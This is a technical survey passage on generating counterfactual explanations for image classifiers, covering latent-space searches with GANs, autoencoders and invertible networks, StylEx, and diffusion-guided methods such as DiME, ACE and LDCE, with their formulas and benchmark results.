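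xGEM, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2018, ran this search on the codes of a variational autoencoder. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, searched over attributes instead. Their GAN edits a photograph according to a list of attribute values, as Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, describe it. Gradient descent adjusts the values until the classifier assigns the edited photograph to the target class, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. The viewer can read off which attributes changed. But such a search can't report a feature that nobody put on the list, and a shortcut is often a feature that nobody thought of.

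An unnamed code doesn't have this limitation, but searching it may return something the developer already knew. A counterfactual for a smile classifier will often just remove the smile. Rodriguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such results trivial because they only exaggerate or remove the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. Their method, DiVE, looks for several changes to the same code. It uses a disentangled latent space, in which separate coordinates tend to control separate properties of the image. One term in the objective rewards differences between the changes, and another mechanism blocks trivial ones. On celebrity faces and a dataset of synthetic symbols, DiVE produced useful, good-quality explanations more often than earlier methods.

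The reward for variety works better on disentangled codes than it would on pixels, where two different patterns of invisible noise would count as variety. Suppose one coordinate controls the smile and another controls lipstick. If the first counterfactual changes the smile, the second has to change something else, and if changing the lipstick also flips the label, the developer has found a shortcut. But if a classifier relies almost entirely on the mouth, the trivial explanation is the correct one, and blocking it in favor of less obvious changes could be misleading.

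STEEX (2022), by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, lets the user choose which parts of the picture may change. Its generator produces an image from a map that labels each area, such as hair, skin or road, and a code for each area's appearance. The search keeps the map fixed and adjusts only the codes of the chosen areas. A developer can therefore test whether changing the hair alone would change the classifier's decision. Because the outlines stay in place, the search can recolour a car but can't remove it, and it would struggle to turn a closed mouth into an open one.

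### Why a step in latent space stays near real images

Dombrowski and colleagues explain mathematically why a search over codes tends to change hair or mouths when the same search over pixels adds noise. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each pixel value per unit of change in each code value. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the code is $J^{T}\nabla f$, where $\nabla f$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. A search with step size $\eta$ therefore changes the code by $\eta J^{T}\nabla f$. To see what this does to the image, multiply by $J$ again. For a small step,

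$$G(z_{\text{new}}) \approx G(z) + \eta\, J J^{T}\, \nabla f$$

A gradient step in pixel space changes the image by $\eta\,\nabla f$. A gradient step in latent space changes it, to first order, by $\eta\,JJ^{T}\nabla f$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. The two steps differ only by the matrix $JJ^{T}$, which depends on the generator and not on the classifier.

A made-up image with two pixels shows the effect of this matrix. Suppose that in every realistic image both pixels are equally bright, so that the data manifold is the diagonal line through the plane of possible images. A generator for this line needs only one code value, $G(z) = (z, z)/\sqrt{2}$. If the classifier's gradient is $(3, -1)$, then

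$$J J^{T} \nabla f = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient is the sum of $(1, 1)$, which points along the diagonal, and $(2, -2)$, which is perpendicular to it. A pixel search follows both parts and ends at an image with unequal pixels. The latent search follows only $(1, 1)$, so it brightens both pixels equally. The score rises by about 1.4 per unit of distance along the diagonal, compared with 3.2 along the full gradient, so if the classifier is linear, the decision boundary is 2.2 times as far away along the diagonal as it is by the shortest route.

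In this example the code has fewer values than the image, so the generator can't leave the diagonal. An invertible network has as many code values as pixel values and can produce any image. Researchers also call it a normalizing flow, because it turns the distribution of images into a normal distribution of codes. Suppose real images have a tenth as much spread across the diagonal as along it. A well-trained network turns one unit of the first code value into one unit along the diagonal, and one unit of the second into 0.1 units across it. Since $J$ appears twice in the formula, the part of the gradient that points across the diagonal is multiplied by $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The step becomes $(1, 1) + 0.01 \cdot (2, -2) = (1.02,\, 0.98)$, which is still almost parallel to the diagonal.

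Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Training makes the network concentrate nearly all its probability on realistic images. The codes always have the same spread, so if realistic images form a very thin layer, the network has to compress the codes strongly in the directions that lead out of that layer. The part of each step that leaves the layer approaches zero as the layer's thickness does. They prove a similar result for autoencoders and GANs, but only by assuming that the generator can produce all the realistic images.

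They tested the theory on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. The classifier separated the upper half of the helix from the lower half. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches over the original coordinates and 0.01 for searches over the codes of an invertible network.

A small off-manifold part can still matter if the classifier is extremely sensitive to it. Each part contributes to the score in proportion to the square of the gradient in its direction. In the two-pixel example, the part along the diagonal raises the score by 2 per unit step, and the part across it by only 0.08. If the gradient across the diagonal were ten times as long as the gradient along it, the two contributions would be equal. Ordinary image classifiers can have very large gradients in directions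 that leave the manifold, which is one way a latent search can still return an adversarial example.

### What invertible networks produced

Dombrowski and colleagues start from the latent code of the factual image and follow the gradient until the target class has a probability of 0.99. They include no penalty for distance and rely on the search to stop close to its starting point. The target is well past the decision boundary, so the changes are larger than needed to change the classification, but they are easy to see. In faces that the classifier labelled "not blond", the search mostly changed the hair. When it turned a handwritten 4 into a 9, it closed the gap at the top and kept the slant and stroke thickness.

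The method also works for networks that output a number instead of a class. Dombrowski and colleagues applied it to a network that counts pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall. The search added people at the edge of the picture or around dark areas to raise the count, and replaced people with floor tiles to lower it. A search over pixels changed the count just as successfully but left the people in the frame in place.

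The distances from the original image show how the two kinds of search differ. These are the averages for the celebrity faces:

| Result | Distance in pixels | Distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search (adversarial example) | 2.8 | 474 |
| Latent search (counterfactual) | 19.1 | 138 |

The adversarial example is much closer to the original than the counterfactual is in pixel space, but more than three times as far away in latent space. Freiesleben had argued that a distance that matches human judgement would also be small for adversarial examples. Latent distance avoids this problem because it doesn't match human judgement. Two photographs that look identical are far apart in latent space because one of them contains a pattern that real photographs don't have. The separation is less clear for handwritten digits, where the latent distances were 41.9 for adversarial examples and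 35.3 for counterfactuals.

Two other methods use invertible networks without a search, which limits what they can explain. Hvilshøj and colleagues moved a code along the line between the centres of two classes. They never ran the classifier, so the result shows how the classes differ in the data but not which of those differences the classifier uses. Sixt and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the codes. Its weights give the direction of change, but the method explains only classifiers built this way.

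The main drawback of an invertible network is its memory use, because every layer has to be as large as the image. For faces 1,024 pixels wide, Dombrowski and colleagues switched to a GAN. They shrank its output to 64 by 64 pixels before passing it to the classifier, so each pixel the classifier received represented a 16-by-16-pixel square in the full-size image. Individual strands of hair may look convincing in such a counterfactual, but they probably had little effect on the classifier's decision.

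### When the reconstruction changes the decision

An autoencoder, unlike an invertible network, recovers the factual image only approximately, often with some blur. A GAN has no encoder, so a procedure called GAN inversion searches for the code whose output most resembles the photograph:

$$z = \arg\min_{\hat z} \bigl\lVert h\bigl(G(\hat z)\bigr) - h(x) \bigr\rVert$$

Here $h$ gives either the pixels or the features that another network computes from them. The search can stop at a poor solution, and there may be no code for that photograph. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, a GAN failed to reproduce an arm in one portrait and altered a patterned background in another. The backgrounds changed even more in the counterfactuals.

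These errors can change the classifier's output. Suppose it gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of "smiling", the reconstruction 0.60, and the counterfactual 0.40. The label flips, but 0.35 of the 0.55 fall happened before the search began. A viewer who compares the counterfactual with the original photograph would attribute the whole fall to the changed mouth, when a lost earring or a smoother background may have caused most of it. Developers should run the classifier on all three images and compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction, as Dombrowski and colleagues do in their difference maps for GANs. If the reconstruction already has the target label, the method has failed to explain the photograph, even if the counterfactual looks good.

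### Progressive exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, replaced the search with a GAN trained to make the edit in one pass. The user supplies a photograph and a desired change $\delta$ in the classifier's probability. For example, if the classifier assigns a face a 0.25 probability of smiling and $\delta$ is 0.5, the network should return the same face edited so that the probability is 0.75. Increasing $\delta$ in steps produces a series of pictures that gradually cross the decision boundary.

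The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins. With a step of 0.1 there are ten bins, and a face with a probability of 0.75 belongs in the eighth. An encoder $E$ turns the photograph into a code, and the generator receives this code along with the number $c$ of the desired bin:

$$x_\delta = G\bigl(E(x),\, c\bigr)$$

Singla and colleagues train the encoder and generator with three losses. The first makes the images realistic. Its discriminator $D$ judges each image together with a bin number:

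$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log D(x, c_x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(x_\delta, c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The bin $c_x$ contains the classifier's output for the real photograph. Since the discriminator also receives the bin number, it can reject a realistic face that doesn't resemble the real faces in that bin. (In practice, Singla and colleagues use a variant of this formula that trains more reliably.)

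The second loss makes the classifier's output match the request. Its main term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x) + \delta \,\big\|\, f(x_\delta)\bigr)$$

If the request is 0.75, this term is zero when the classifier returns 0.75 and 0.13 when it returns 0.5. Another term encodes the order of the bins in the discriminator, so that bin eight is closer to bin seven than to bin one.

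The third loss preserves everything else in the photograph. It requires the generator to reproduce the original when the user requests no change, and to restore the original from the altered image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{same}} = \bigl\lVert x - G(E(x), c_x) \bigr\rVert_1 + \bigl\lVert x - G(E(x_\delta), c_x) \bigr\rVert_1$$

The pictures were much sharper than xGEM's. For a smile classifier, the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more realistic images, was 35.8, against 106.3 for xGEM. A face-recognition network identified the altered face as the same person in 85.3% of cases, against 0% for xGEM, whose autoencoder blurred the faces too much. But when Singla and colleagues measured how often a counterfactual's code was still closest to that of its own original, both methods scored about 88%, which shows that the code can stay close even when the face is no longer recognizable.

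Singla and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time, for a classifier of young and old faces:

| Loss removed | Fréchet inception distance | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| Realism | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| Match with the classifier | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| Preservation of the original | 72.2 | 0.0% |

Pictures from a generator trained without the classifier loss score better on both measures than those from the full method, probably because training then pushes the generator less to change the face. But an unchanged face doesn't explain the classifier's decision. The figures are also unstable. When Singla and colleagues raised the weight of the classifier loss from 1 to 10 and then to 100, the share of faces that kept their identity went from 72% to 97% and then to 42%. Differences of a few points between such methods are therefore weak evidence unless someone has repeated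 the training.

To test whether the method can reveal a shortcut, Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and another on balanced data. When the target was "not smiling", the counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender in 35% of cases for the biased classifier and 8% for the other. When the target was "smiling", the figures were 12% and 7%, so the method detected the bias mainly when the target was "not smiling". Singla and colleagues also warn that a GAN reproduces any bias in its own training images. Comparing the two classifiers is therefore more informative than either figure alone, but a developer normally has no unbiased classifier to compare with.

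*DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration, which produces one series of pictures for each photograph, finds only a single way to change the classifier's output. If a classifier uses both wrinkles and glasses to estimate age, the series may change both at once, and a viewer can't tell whether either change alone would have been enough. *DISSECT* modifies the method by giving the generator an extra input that selects among several ways to change the output.

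### StylEx: one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* addresses this problem with the StylEx method, which uses StyleGAN2. This GAN converts each code into a long list of numbers, called style coordinates, which control the layers of the generator. Earlier research had found that many of these coordinates affect just one recognisable property, such as the size of the pupils. StylEx trains the GAN for a particular classifier and then looks for the coordinates that change that classifier's output.

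During training, an encoder turns each photograph $x$ into a code. The generator receives the code and the classifier's output $C(x)$, and tries to reproduce the photograph. One set of losses compares the reconstruction $x'$ with the original in terms of pixels, the features of another network, and codes. The usual GAN losses make it realistic. The last loss compares what the classifier outputs for the two images:

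$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(C(x') \,\big\|\, C(x)\bigr)$$

This directly penalises reconstruction errors that change the prediction, which are the ones that matter most for an explanation. StylEx trains the generator to preserve the classifier's output and searches later for changes that alter it, whereas progressive exaggeration trains the generator to change the output itself.

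The search, AttFind, works on a set of photographs that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class:

1. For each photograph, shift one style coordinate up or down, generate the new image and record how much the target's logit rises. Do this for every coordinate in both directions.
2. Average the effects over all the photographs. Discard any coordinate that raises the target's logit in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
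3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the photographs in which this change raised the logit by more than a set threshold, since the coordinate already explains them.
5. Repeat with the remaining photographs until none are left or the list of attributes is long enough.

The removal in step 4 keeps the list varied. Suppose there are three photographs of cats, the target is "dog", the threshold is 1, and three coordinates have the following effects:

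| Change | Cat A | Cat B | Cat C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Larger pupils | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Open mouth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

AttFind selects the ears first and removes cats A and B. Only cat C is left, so the mouth comes second, even though larger pupils had a bigger average effect at the start. Ranking by average effect would have put the pupils second and left cat C without an explanation.

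For a particular photograph, StylEx tries all the attributes on the list and shows those with the largest effects. If no single attribute flips the label, it adds them one by one, choosing the most effective at each step. In one example, a classifier switched its label for a leaf from "sick" to "healthy" only after StylEx changed three attributes together. StylEx needs gradients for training but not for this search.

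The main test measured how often changes to at most ten attributes flipped the label, using 1,000 photographs for each classifier. It compared StylEx with two simpler versions that used a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One used AttFind. The other selected coordinates whose values differed most between images with different labels, a method that Wu and colleagues had developed for image editing. The flip rates were:

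| Classifier | StylEx | Standard GAN, AttFind | Standard GAN, coordinates chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all of the gain comes from AttFind, and training the GAN with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. That training matters much more for retinal scans. A standard GAN generated only healthy retinas, so no search through its latent space could have found signs of disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes usually didn't flip the label. Changing forty flipped it in 94% of cases, but that is a lot of changes for one explanation. People shown the attributes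 could mostly tell them apart, but the flip rates alone don't establish that a viewer would understand them.

Training with the classifier may also introduce a problem, because the classifier loss is small whenever the classifier gives the right output, even if a person can't see why. The generator could partly lower this loss by adding faint patterns that the classifier responds to, much like those in an adversarial example. The discriminator makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Progressive exaggeration also has a third loss that rewards the generator for hiding traces of the original face in the altered one, since they make the original easier to restore. A separately trained generator gets no such reward.

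### Retraining, rare features and aligned pictures

Progressive exaggeration and StylEx both require a new GAN for every classifier. If a developer updates her classifier after finding a fault, she has to retrain the GAN before she can check the repair. A separately trained generator avoids this retraining but may leave out rare features, as with the retinal scans. The classifier may therefore use a feature that the search never shows, because the generator can't produce it. The mathematical guarantee for GANs and autoencoders doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that the generator can produce every realistic image.

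Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, kept an existing GAN and trained only a small network that predicts how to shift a latent code to change a given attribute, such as baldness. They considered autoencoders less suitable because these tend to lose detail in complex images. Their method then computes each attribute's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the probability that removing the attribute would change the classifier's label to negative, among images that have the attribute and are labelled positive. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the attribute would change the label to positive, among images that lack the attribute and are labelled negative.

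These figures describe many decisions at once, which a single counterfactual can't do. However, shifting one attribute often changed others. Alipour and colleagues regard this as realistic, because attributes such as age and baldness occur together. But it makes it harder to find out which attribute the classifier uses, because an effect credited to baldness may have been caused by a change in apparent age.

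All these methods work best on pictures of one object in a standard position. StylEx was tested on faces, animal heads, single leaves and retinal scans. The paper also shows examples for a classifier of 200 bird species, but reports no flip rate for it. Photographs of whole scenes are harder. When Zhao and colleagues searched the latent space of a GAN trained on a large set of scene photographs, the results differed so much from the originals that, according to Dombrowski and colleagues, it was hard to identify the features that mattered. Poor inversion or the random search may have been the cause.

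### Latent editing in 2025 and 2026

The plain search is still in use. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) encodes an image with a VAE or by GAN inversion, and then repeats a single update until the classifier's output reaches the target:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f\bigl(G(z)\bigr)$$

The paper recommends this approach because it works with any generator that has a compact latent space, including one trained by someone else. The term "adversarial attacks" in its title is accurate for these edits, because only the generator stops the update from producing noise.

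Researchers have also used invertible networks to handle uncertainty about the classifier. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains one on how much an ensemble of models agrees about each input. When searching, the user can set how much agreement a counterfactual needs without retraining the network. A counterfactual that most of the models accept is more likely to remain valid if someone later replaces the classifier. For images, recent research has moved towards flow matching, a way of training flow models that *LeapFactual* and *CounterFlow* (2026) both use.

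*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) combines a latent space of separate components with a diffusion model as the decoder. It can edit an image without gradients. One option is to reverse the sign of a single component, for example to turn the presence of a feature into its absence. The other begins by approximating the classifier with a linear function of the code, $w^{T}z$, whose sign gives the class. To cross the boundary along a chosen component $v_k$, the method adds

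$$\delta = \frac{-2\, w^{T} z}{w^{T} v_k}\, v_k$$

to the code, which exactly reverses the sign of $w^{T}z$. With $w = (2, 1)$ and $z = (1, 1)$, for instance, the value is 3. Changing only the first component requires a shift of −3, and changing only the second requires −6, so the first is the cheaper way to change the decision.

This formula replaces hundreds of search steps with one calculation and gives a separate counterfactual for each component. But it shifts the code twice as far as needed to reach the boundary, and it guarantees a new label only in the linear approximation. If the real classifier responds differently so far from the original code, the decoded image may keep its old label, and a developer will find out only by running the classifier on it.

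With $M_t$ for this mask and $\tilde z_{t-1}$ for the original photograph noised to the same level, the next noisy image is

$$z_{t-1} = M_t \odot (\text{guided step}) + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde z_{t-1}$$

Outside the mask, the image is kept the same as the original photograph at the matching noise level throughout denoising. A second mask, with a half or a quarter as many pixels, limits changes to the clean estimate in the same way. Errors in the estimate therefore can't accumulate across the face, and the mask can move with the edit as a smile spreads from the lips to the cheeks. On CelebA smiles, the FID was 4.21 with a fixed mask and 0.71 with the moving masks.

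MaskDiME needs no new training, since it uses the same diffusion model as DiME. On 1,000 CelebA faces, it was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and it used about a tenth of ACE's memory. It flipped at least 99.4% of labels on every data set, including the ImageNet pairs where DiME had failed. On street scenes, ACE's pictures were more realistic, with an FID of 1.02 against MaskDiME's 3.19. Guo and colleagues caution that with many classes the gradients are noisy and may misplace the mask.

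Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, question whether the noise level should change at all during the edit. At high noise the model can alter almost anything, including the background, and at low noise it can no longer open a mouth. FiRe therefore picks one level in between and stays there. It mixes the photograph with noise,

$$z = (1 - r)\,x + r\,\epsilon, \qquad r = 0.4$$

and then repeatedly adjusts this one noisy image, up to 15 times. A network called Pixel Mean Flow turns it into a clean picture in a single pass, for which it has had special training, so the blur of the Tweedie estimate is less of a problem. The choice of level matters. At $r = 0.2$ the flip rate for smiles on CelebA-HQ, a sharper set of celebrity faces, was only 87.3%, and at $r = 0.6$ the FID rose from 1.98 to 8.14.

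## Guiding a diffusion or flow model with the classifier's gradients

A diffusion model makes a picture in many small denoising steps, and a counterfactual method can push the picture towards the target class at each step. Most such methods use the classifier's gradients to do this, so the developer needs access to them. The diffusion model usually doesn't need retraining, so she can use one model of faces to explain many face classifiers.

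### A guided denoising step

As in the opening section, noising an image $x$ up to step $t$ gives

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. A number $\beta_t$ controls how much noise step $t$ adds, and $\alpha_t$ is the product of $1-\beta$ over all the steps so far. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, which concerns classifiers of scanned documents, give the formulas for going back. A network predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, and the model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with a small variance $\Sigma_t$ and the mean

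$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

This subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and rescales the rest. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 for generating images of a chosen class, shifts the mean:

$$\tilde\mu_t = \mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} \log p(y \mid z_t)$$

Here $y$ is the target class, since $t$ now counts steps. The parameter $s$ sets the guidance strength. Suppose the mean for one pixel is 0.40, the variance is 0.01, and the log-probability of "smiling" rises by 3 per unit of brightness. With $s = 1$ the mean moves to 0.43, and with $s = 8$ it moves to 0.64.

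Counterfactual methods start from a partly noised copy of the factual image and usually penalize distance from the original. Guo and colleagues, for instance, divide the process into 200 steps and start at step 60.

The guidance formula requires the classifier's probability at $z_t$, which is a noisy image. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its output and gradient for a noisy face mean little. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a special classifier on noisy images. That works for generating pictures, but an explanation has to be about the classifier the developer already has. Each method therefore needs a way to turn $z_t$ into a clean image that it can give to that classifier.

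### Full denoising or a single estimate

DiME, the method that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2022, denoises completely at every step. After each guided step it sets the noisy image aside, runs the ordinary denoising process down to a clean picture, computes the gradient there, and returns to the noisy image for the next guided step. If 60 steps remain, a full run takes 60 calls to the denoising network, the next one takes 59, and so on, for a total of about

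$$60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = \frac{60 \times 61}{2} = 1{,}830$$

Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the cost.

DiME avoids one further expense. The exact gradient with respect to $z_t$ would have to pass backwards through the whole inner run. DiME takes the gradient at the clean image $x_t$ and rescales it:

$$\nabla_{z_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t} L$$

The factor comes from solving the noising formula for $x$ while treating the noise as constant. The loss $L$ has three parts: one is small when the classifier favours the target class, one compares the features that another network extracts from the edited and original images, and one is the L1 distance between the two images' pixels. DiME tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 on the first part until one works.

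FastDiME, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), replaces the inner run with one calculation. The network has already predicted the noise, so solving the noising formula for $x$ gives an estimate of the clean image, known as Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Inserting the noising formula for $z_t$ shows how wrong the estimate is:

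$$\hat x_0 - x = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\bigl(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

An error in the predicted noise shrinks to a third of its size in the estimated clean image when $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, is unchanged at 0.5 and triples at 0.1. The same error therefore distorts the estimate most in the early, noisiest steps. Even a perfectly trained network returns an average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. If the noise hides whether a mouth is open, the average has a blurred mouth that is neither open nor closed, and the classifier's gradient on that image may be a poor guide.

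Guo and colleagues tested the one-step estimate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, at 128 by 128 pixels. With full denoising, DiME's pictures for a smile classifier had a Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower for more realistic images) of 3.17 and a flip rate of 97.2%. Replacing full denoising with the one-step estimate raised the FID to 95.76 and lowered the flip rate to 55.2%. Multiplying the guidance by eight flipped every label, but the FID was still 15.94 and the faces had visible artefacts. FastDiME limits the edit with a mask of the pixels that differ from the original, and its published FID of 4.18 is only slightly worse than DiME's.

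Neither DiME nor FastDiME works well on ImageNet. Sobieski and colleagues ran both on three pairs of similar classes: sorrel horses and zebras, Persian and Egyptian cats, and cougars and cheetahs. DiME flipped none of the labels, and FastDiME flipped between 14% and 20%.

### Keeping adversarial changes out

The classifier's gradient can still point towards an adversarial example when the image is clean. Saifullah and colleagues had this problem when they guided a diffusion model directly with a document classifier's gradients, and others had already found it with photographs.

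DVCE, the method from *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, adds a second classifier, made robust by adversarial training, whose gradients favour visible features. Saifullah and colleagues describe the method as projecting the robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around the original classifier's gradient. With a cone of 30 degrees, a robust gradient 20 degrees from the original one stays unchanged, while one 80 degrees away is rotated until it is 30 degrees away. A small step in the resulting direction raises the original classifier's probability for the target class, because that direction is less than 90 degrees from the original gradient.

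Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, describe the projection the other way round, as turning the original gradient towards the robust one. They object that when the two gradients differ a lot, the picture mostly reflects the robust classifier, and viewers may attribute what that classifier has learned to the network they wanted to understand. The objection has some force under either description, because a cone of 30 degrees in a space with 196,608 dimensions contains a great many directions, and the robust classifier determines which of them the search follows.

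Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's second method, ACE (2023), needs no second classifier. It runs the kind of search that produces adversarial examples, but passes every candidate through the diffusion model before the classifier receives it. With $N$ for adding noise up to a fixed level and $D$ for the denoising steps that follow, each update is roughly

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \eta\,\nabla_{x'} \Bigl[ L\bigl(f(D(N(x'))),\, y\bigr) + \mu\, d(x, x') \Bigr]$$

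Noising and denoising erase faint patterns, so little of an invisible change reaches the classifier. The gradient also passes back through the denoising steps, which suppresses directions that lead away from realistic images, much as the generator's Jacobian does in a latent search.

The image this search produces can differ slightly from the original everywhere, so ACE has a second stage. It marks the regions that changed most, restores the original content everywhere else, and uses the inpainting procedure RePaint to make the parts fit together. In a counterfactual that changes a smile, this should keep the new mouth and restore the wallpaper. The second stage can also undo part of what changed the label, and the search, which has already finished, cannot correct for this.

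With an L1 penalty on the distance, ACE reached an FID of 1.27 and a flip rate of 97.6% for smiles on CelebA. With an L2 penalty, the flip rate was 84.3%. On BDD100K, a set of street scenes for which the classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, ACE flipped 99.9% of labels, compared with 90.5% for DiME. On the ImageNet pairs, the L1 version had flip rates between 47% and 85%.

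### Working in a compressed space

A latent diffusion model first compresses the image into a smaller code with an autoencoder, then adds and removes noise in that code. A 256 by 256 pixel color image consists of 196,608 numbers, while its code in the image generator Stable Diffusion has 4,096. A counterfactual method can estimate the clean code with Tweedie's formula, decode it, and run the classifier on the decoded image.

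LDCE, which Farid, Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the diffusion model itself to filter the classifier's gradient. A diffusion model that can generate a chosen class also contains an implicit classifier. Its gradient follows from the difference between the noise it predicts with the class as an input and the noise it predicts without it:

$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(y \mid z_t) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

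LDCE divides the code into patches and compares the two gradients in each. It sets the classifier's gradient to zero in patches where the angle between them exceeds a threshold.

This filter should remove most adversarial noise, which is unlikely to match the diffusion model's gradient. It might also hide a shortcut that the classifier has learned. Boreiko and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers associate Granny Smith apples with watermarks. If the diffusion model hasn't learned the same association, the two gradients will differ where a watermark would go, and LDCE will delete the part of the classifier's gradient that would reveal the shortcut.

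Saifullah and colleagues adopted this filter for scanned documents and added a refinement stage. Document classifiers often depend on layout and typeface, so guidance tends to alter the entire page, and a reader can't tell which changes mattered. The refinement stage goes through the counterfactual patch by patch and restores the original wherever a change isn't needed to get the target label. They tested the method on three collections of documents and three classifiers, and report better results than LDCE on flipping labels, closeness to the original and realism.

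Luu and colleagues instead decide where to edit before they start. Their method, ECED, works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map of the regions that support the original label, and let the edit touch only the part above a threshold.
2. Adjust the code of the background and fine-tune the decoder, over 500 steps, until the decoded background matches the photograph.
3. Add a little noise to the code, denoise it with a text prompt for the target class, decode it and run the classifier.
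4. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the code, set it to zero outside the mask, update the code and return to step 3.

Luu and colleagues prove that discarding part of the gradient still lets a small enough step reduce the error. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ keeps only the entries inside the mask, then $u \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert^2$, which is positive unless the mask removes everything. The angle between $u$ and $v$ is therefore below 90 degrees. However, a very small mask can leave too little of the gradient to change the classifier's decision. On 100 random photographs, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

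ECED flipped at least 98% of labels on the three ImageNet pairs without a robust classifier. It took about 150 seconds per image, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE, so the compressed space saved little time once the method had to fine-tune a decoder for each photograph. The text prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. If a cougar gains spots, the classifier's gradient may have caused them, but Stable Diffusion has learned what cheetahs look like and might have added them without the gradient.

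### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues argue that a search for the smallest change can go wrong even when it stays on the data manifold. Among realistic images, a classifier's score still has small bumps that have little to do with what the classifier generally responds to, and the search can exploit these bumps or get stuck on them.

A made-up score in one dimension shows how a search gets stuck. Let $z$ be how far a mouth has opened, from 0 to 1, and let the score for the target class be $z + 0.1 \sin(50z)$. The score rises overall as the mouth opens, but its slope, $1 + 5\cos(50z)$, swings between −4 and 6. A search that follows the slope upwards from $z = 0$ stops at about 0.035, where the slope first reaches zero and the mouth has hardly moved. The average slope over a full period of the sine is 1, so a search that followed this average would continue until the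 mouth was open.

Averaging the gradient around every image would take too much computation. Bender and colleagues instead train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's outputs. They train it on altered images, such as adversarial examples and blends of two photographs, and give it smoother internal functions, so that it learns the broad shape of the score without the ripples. The full algorithm, which they call the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), is:

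1. Train the surrogate $\hat f$ to match the classifier $f$.
2. Start from the factual image. Add noise, denoise, run $\hat f$ on the result, and take a gradient step away from the current label.
3. Undo any part of the step that repeats a change from an earlier counterfactual.
4. Restore the original pixels in the regions that have changed little, using RePaint.
5. Run the original classifier $f$. If its score has not passed the required threshold, take another gradient step from the current image and repeat steps 3 to 5.
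6. Save the counterfactual, lock its changes and start again from the factual image to find another one.
7. Group the counterfactuals by the direction of their changes across the whole data set, and put those from the groups with the largest changes first.

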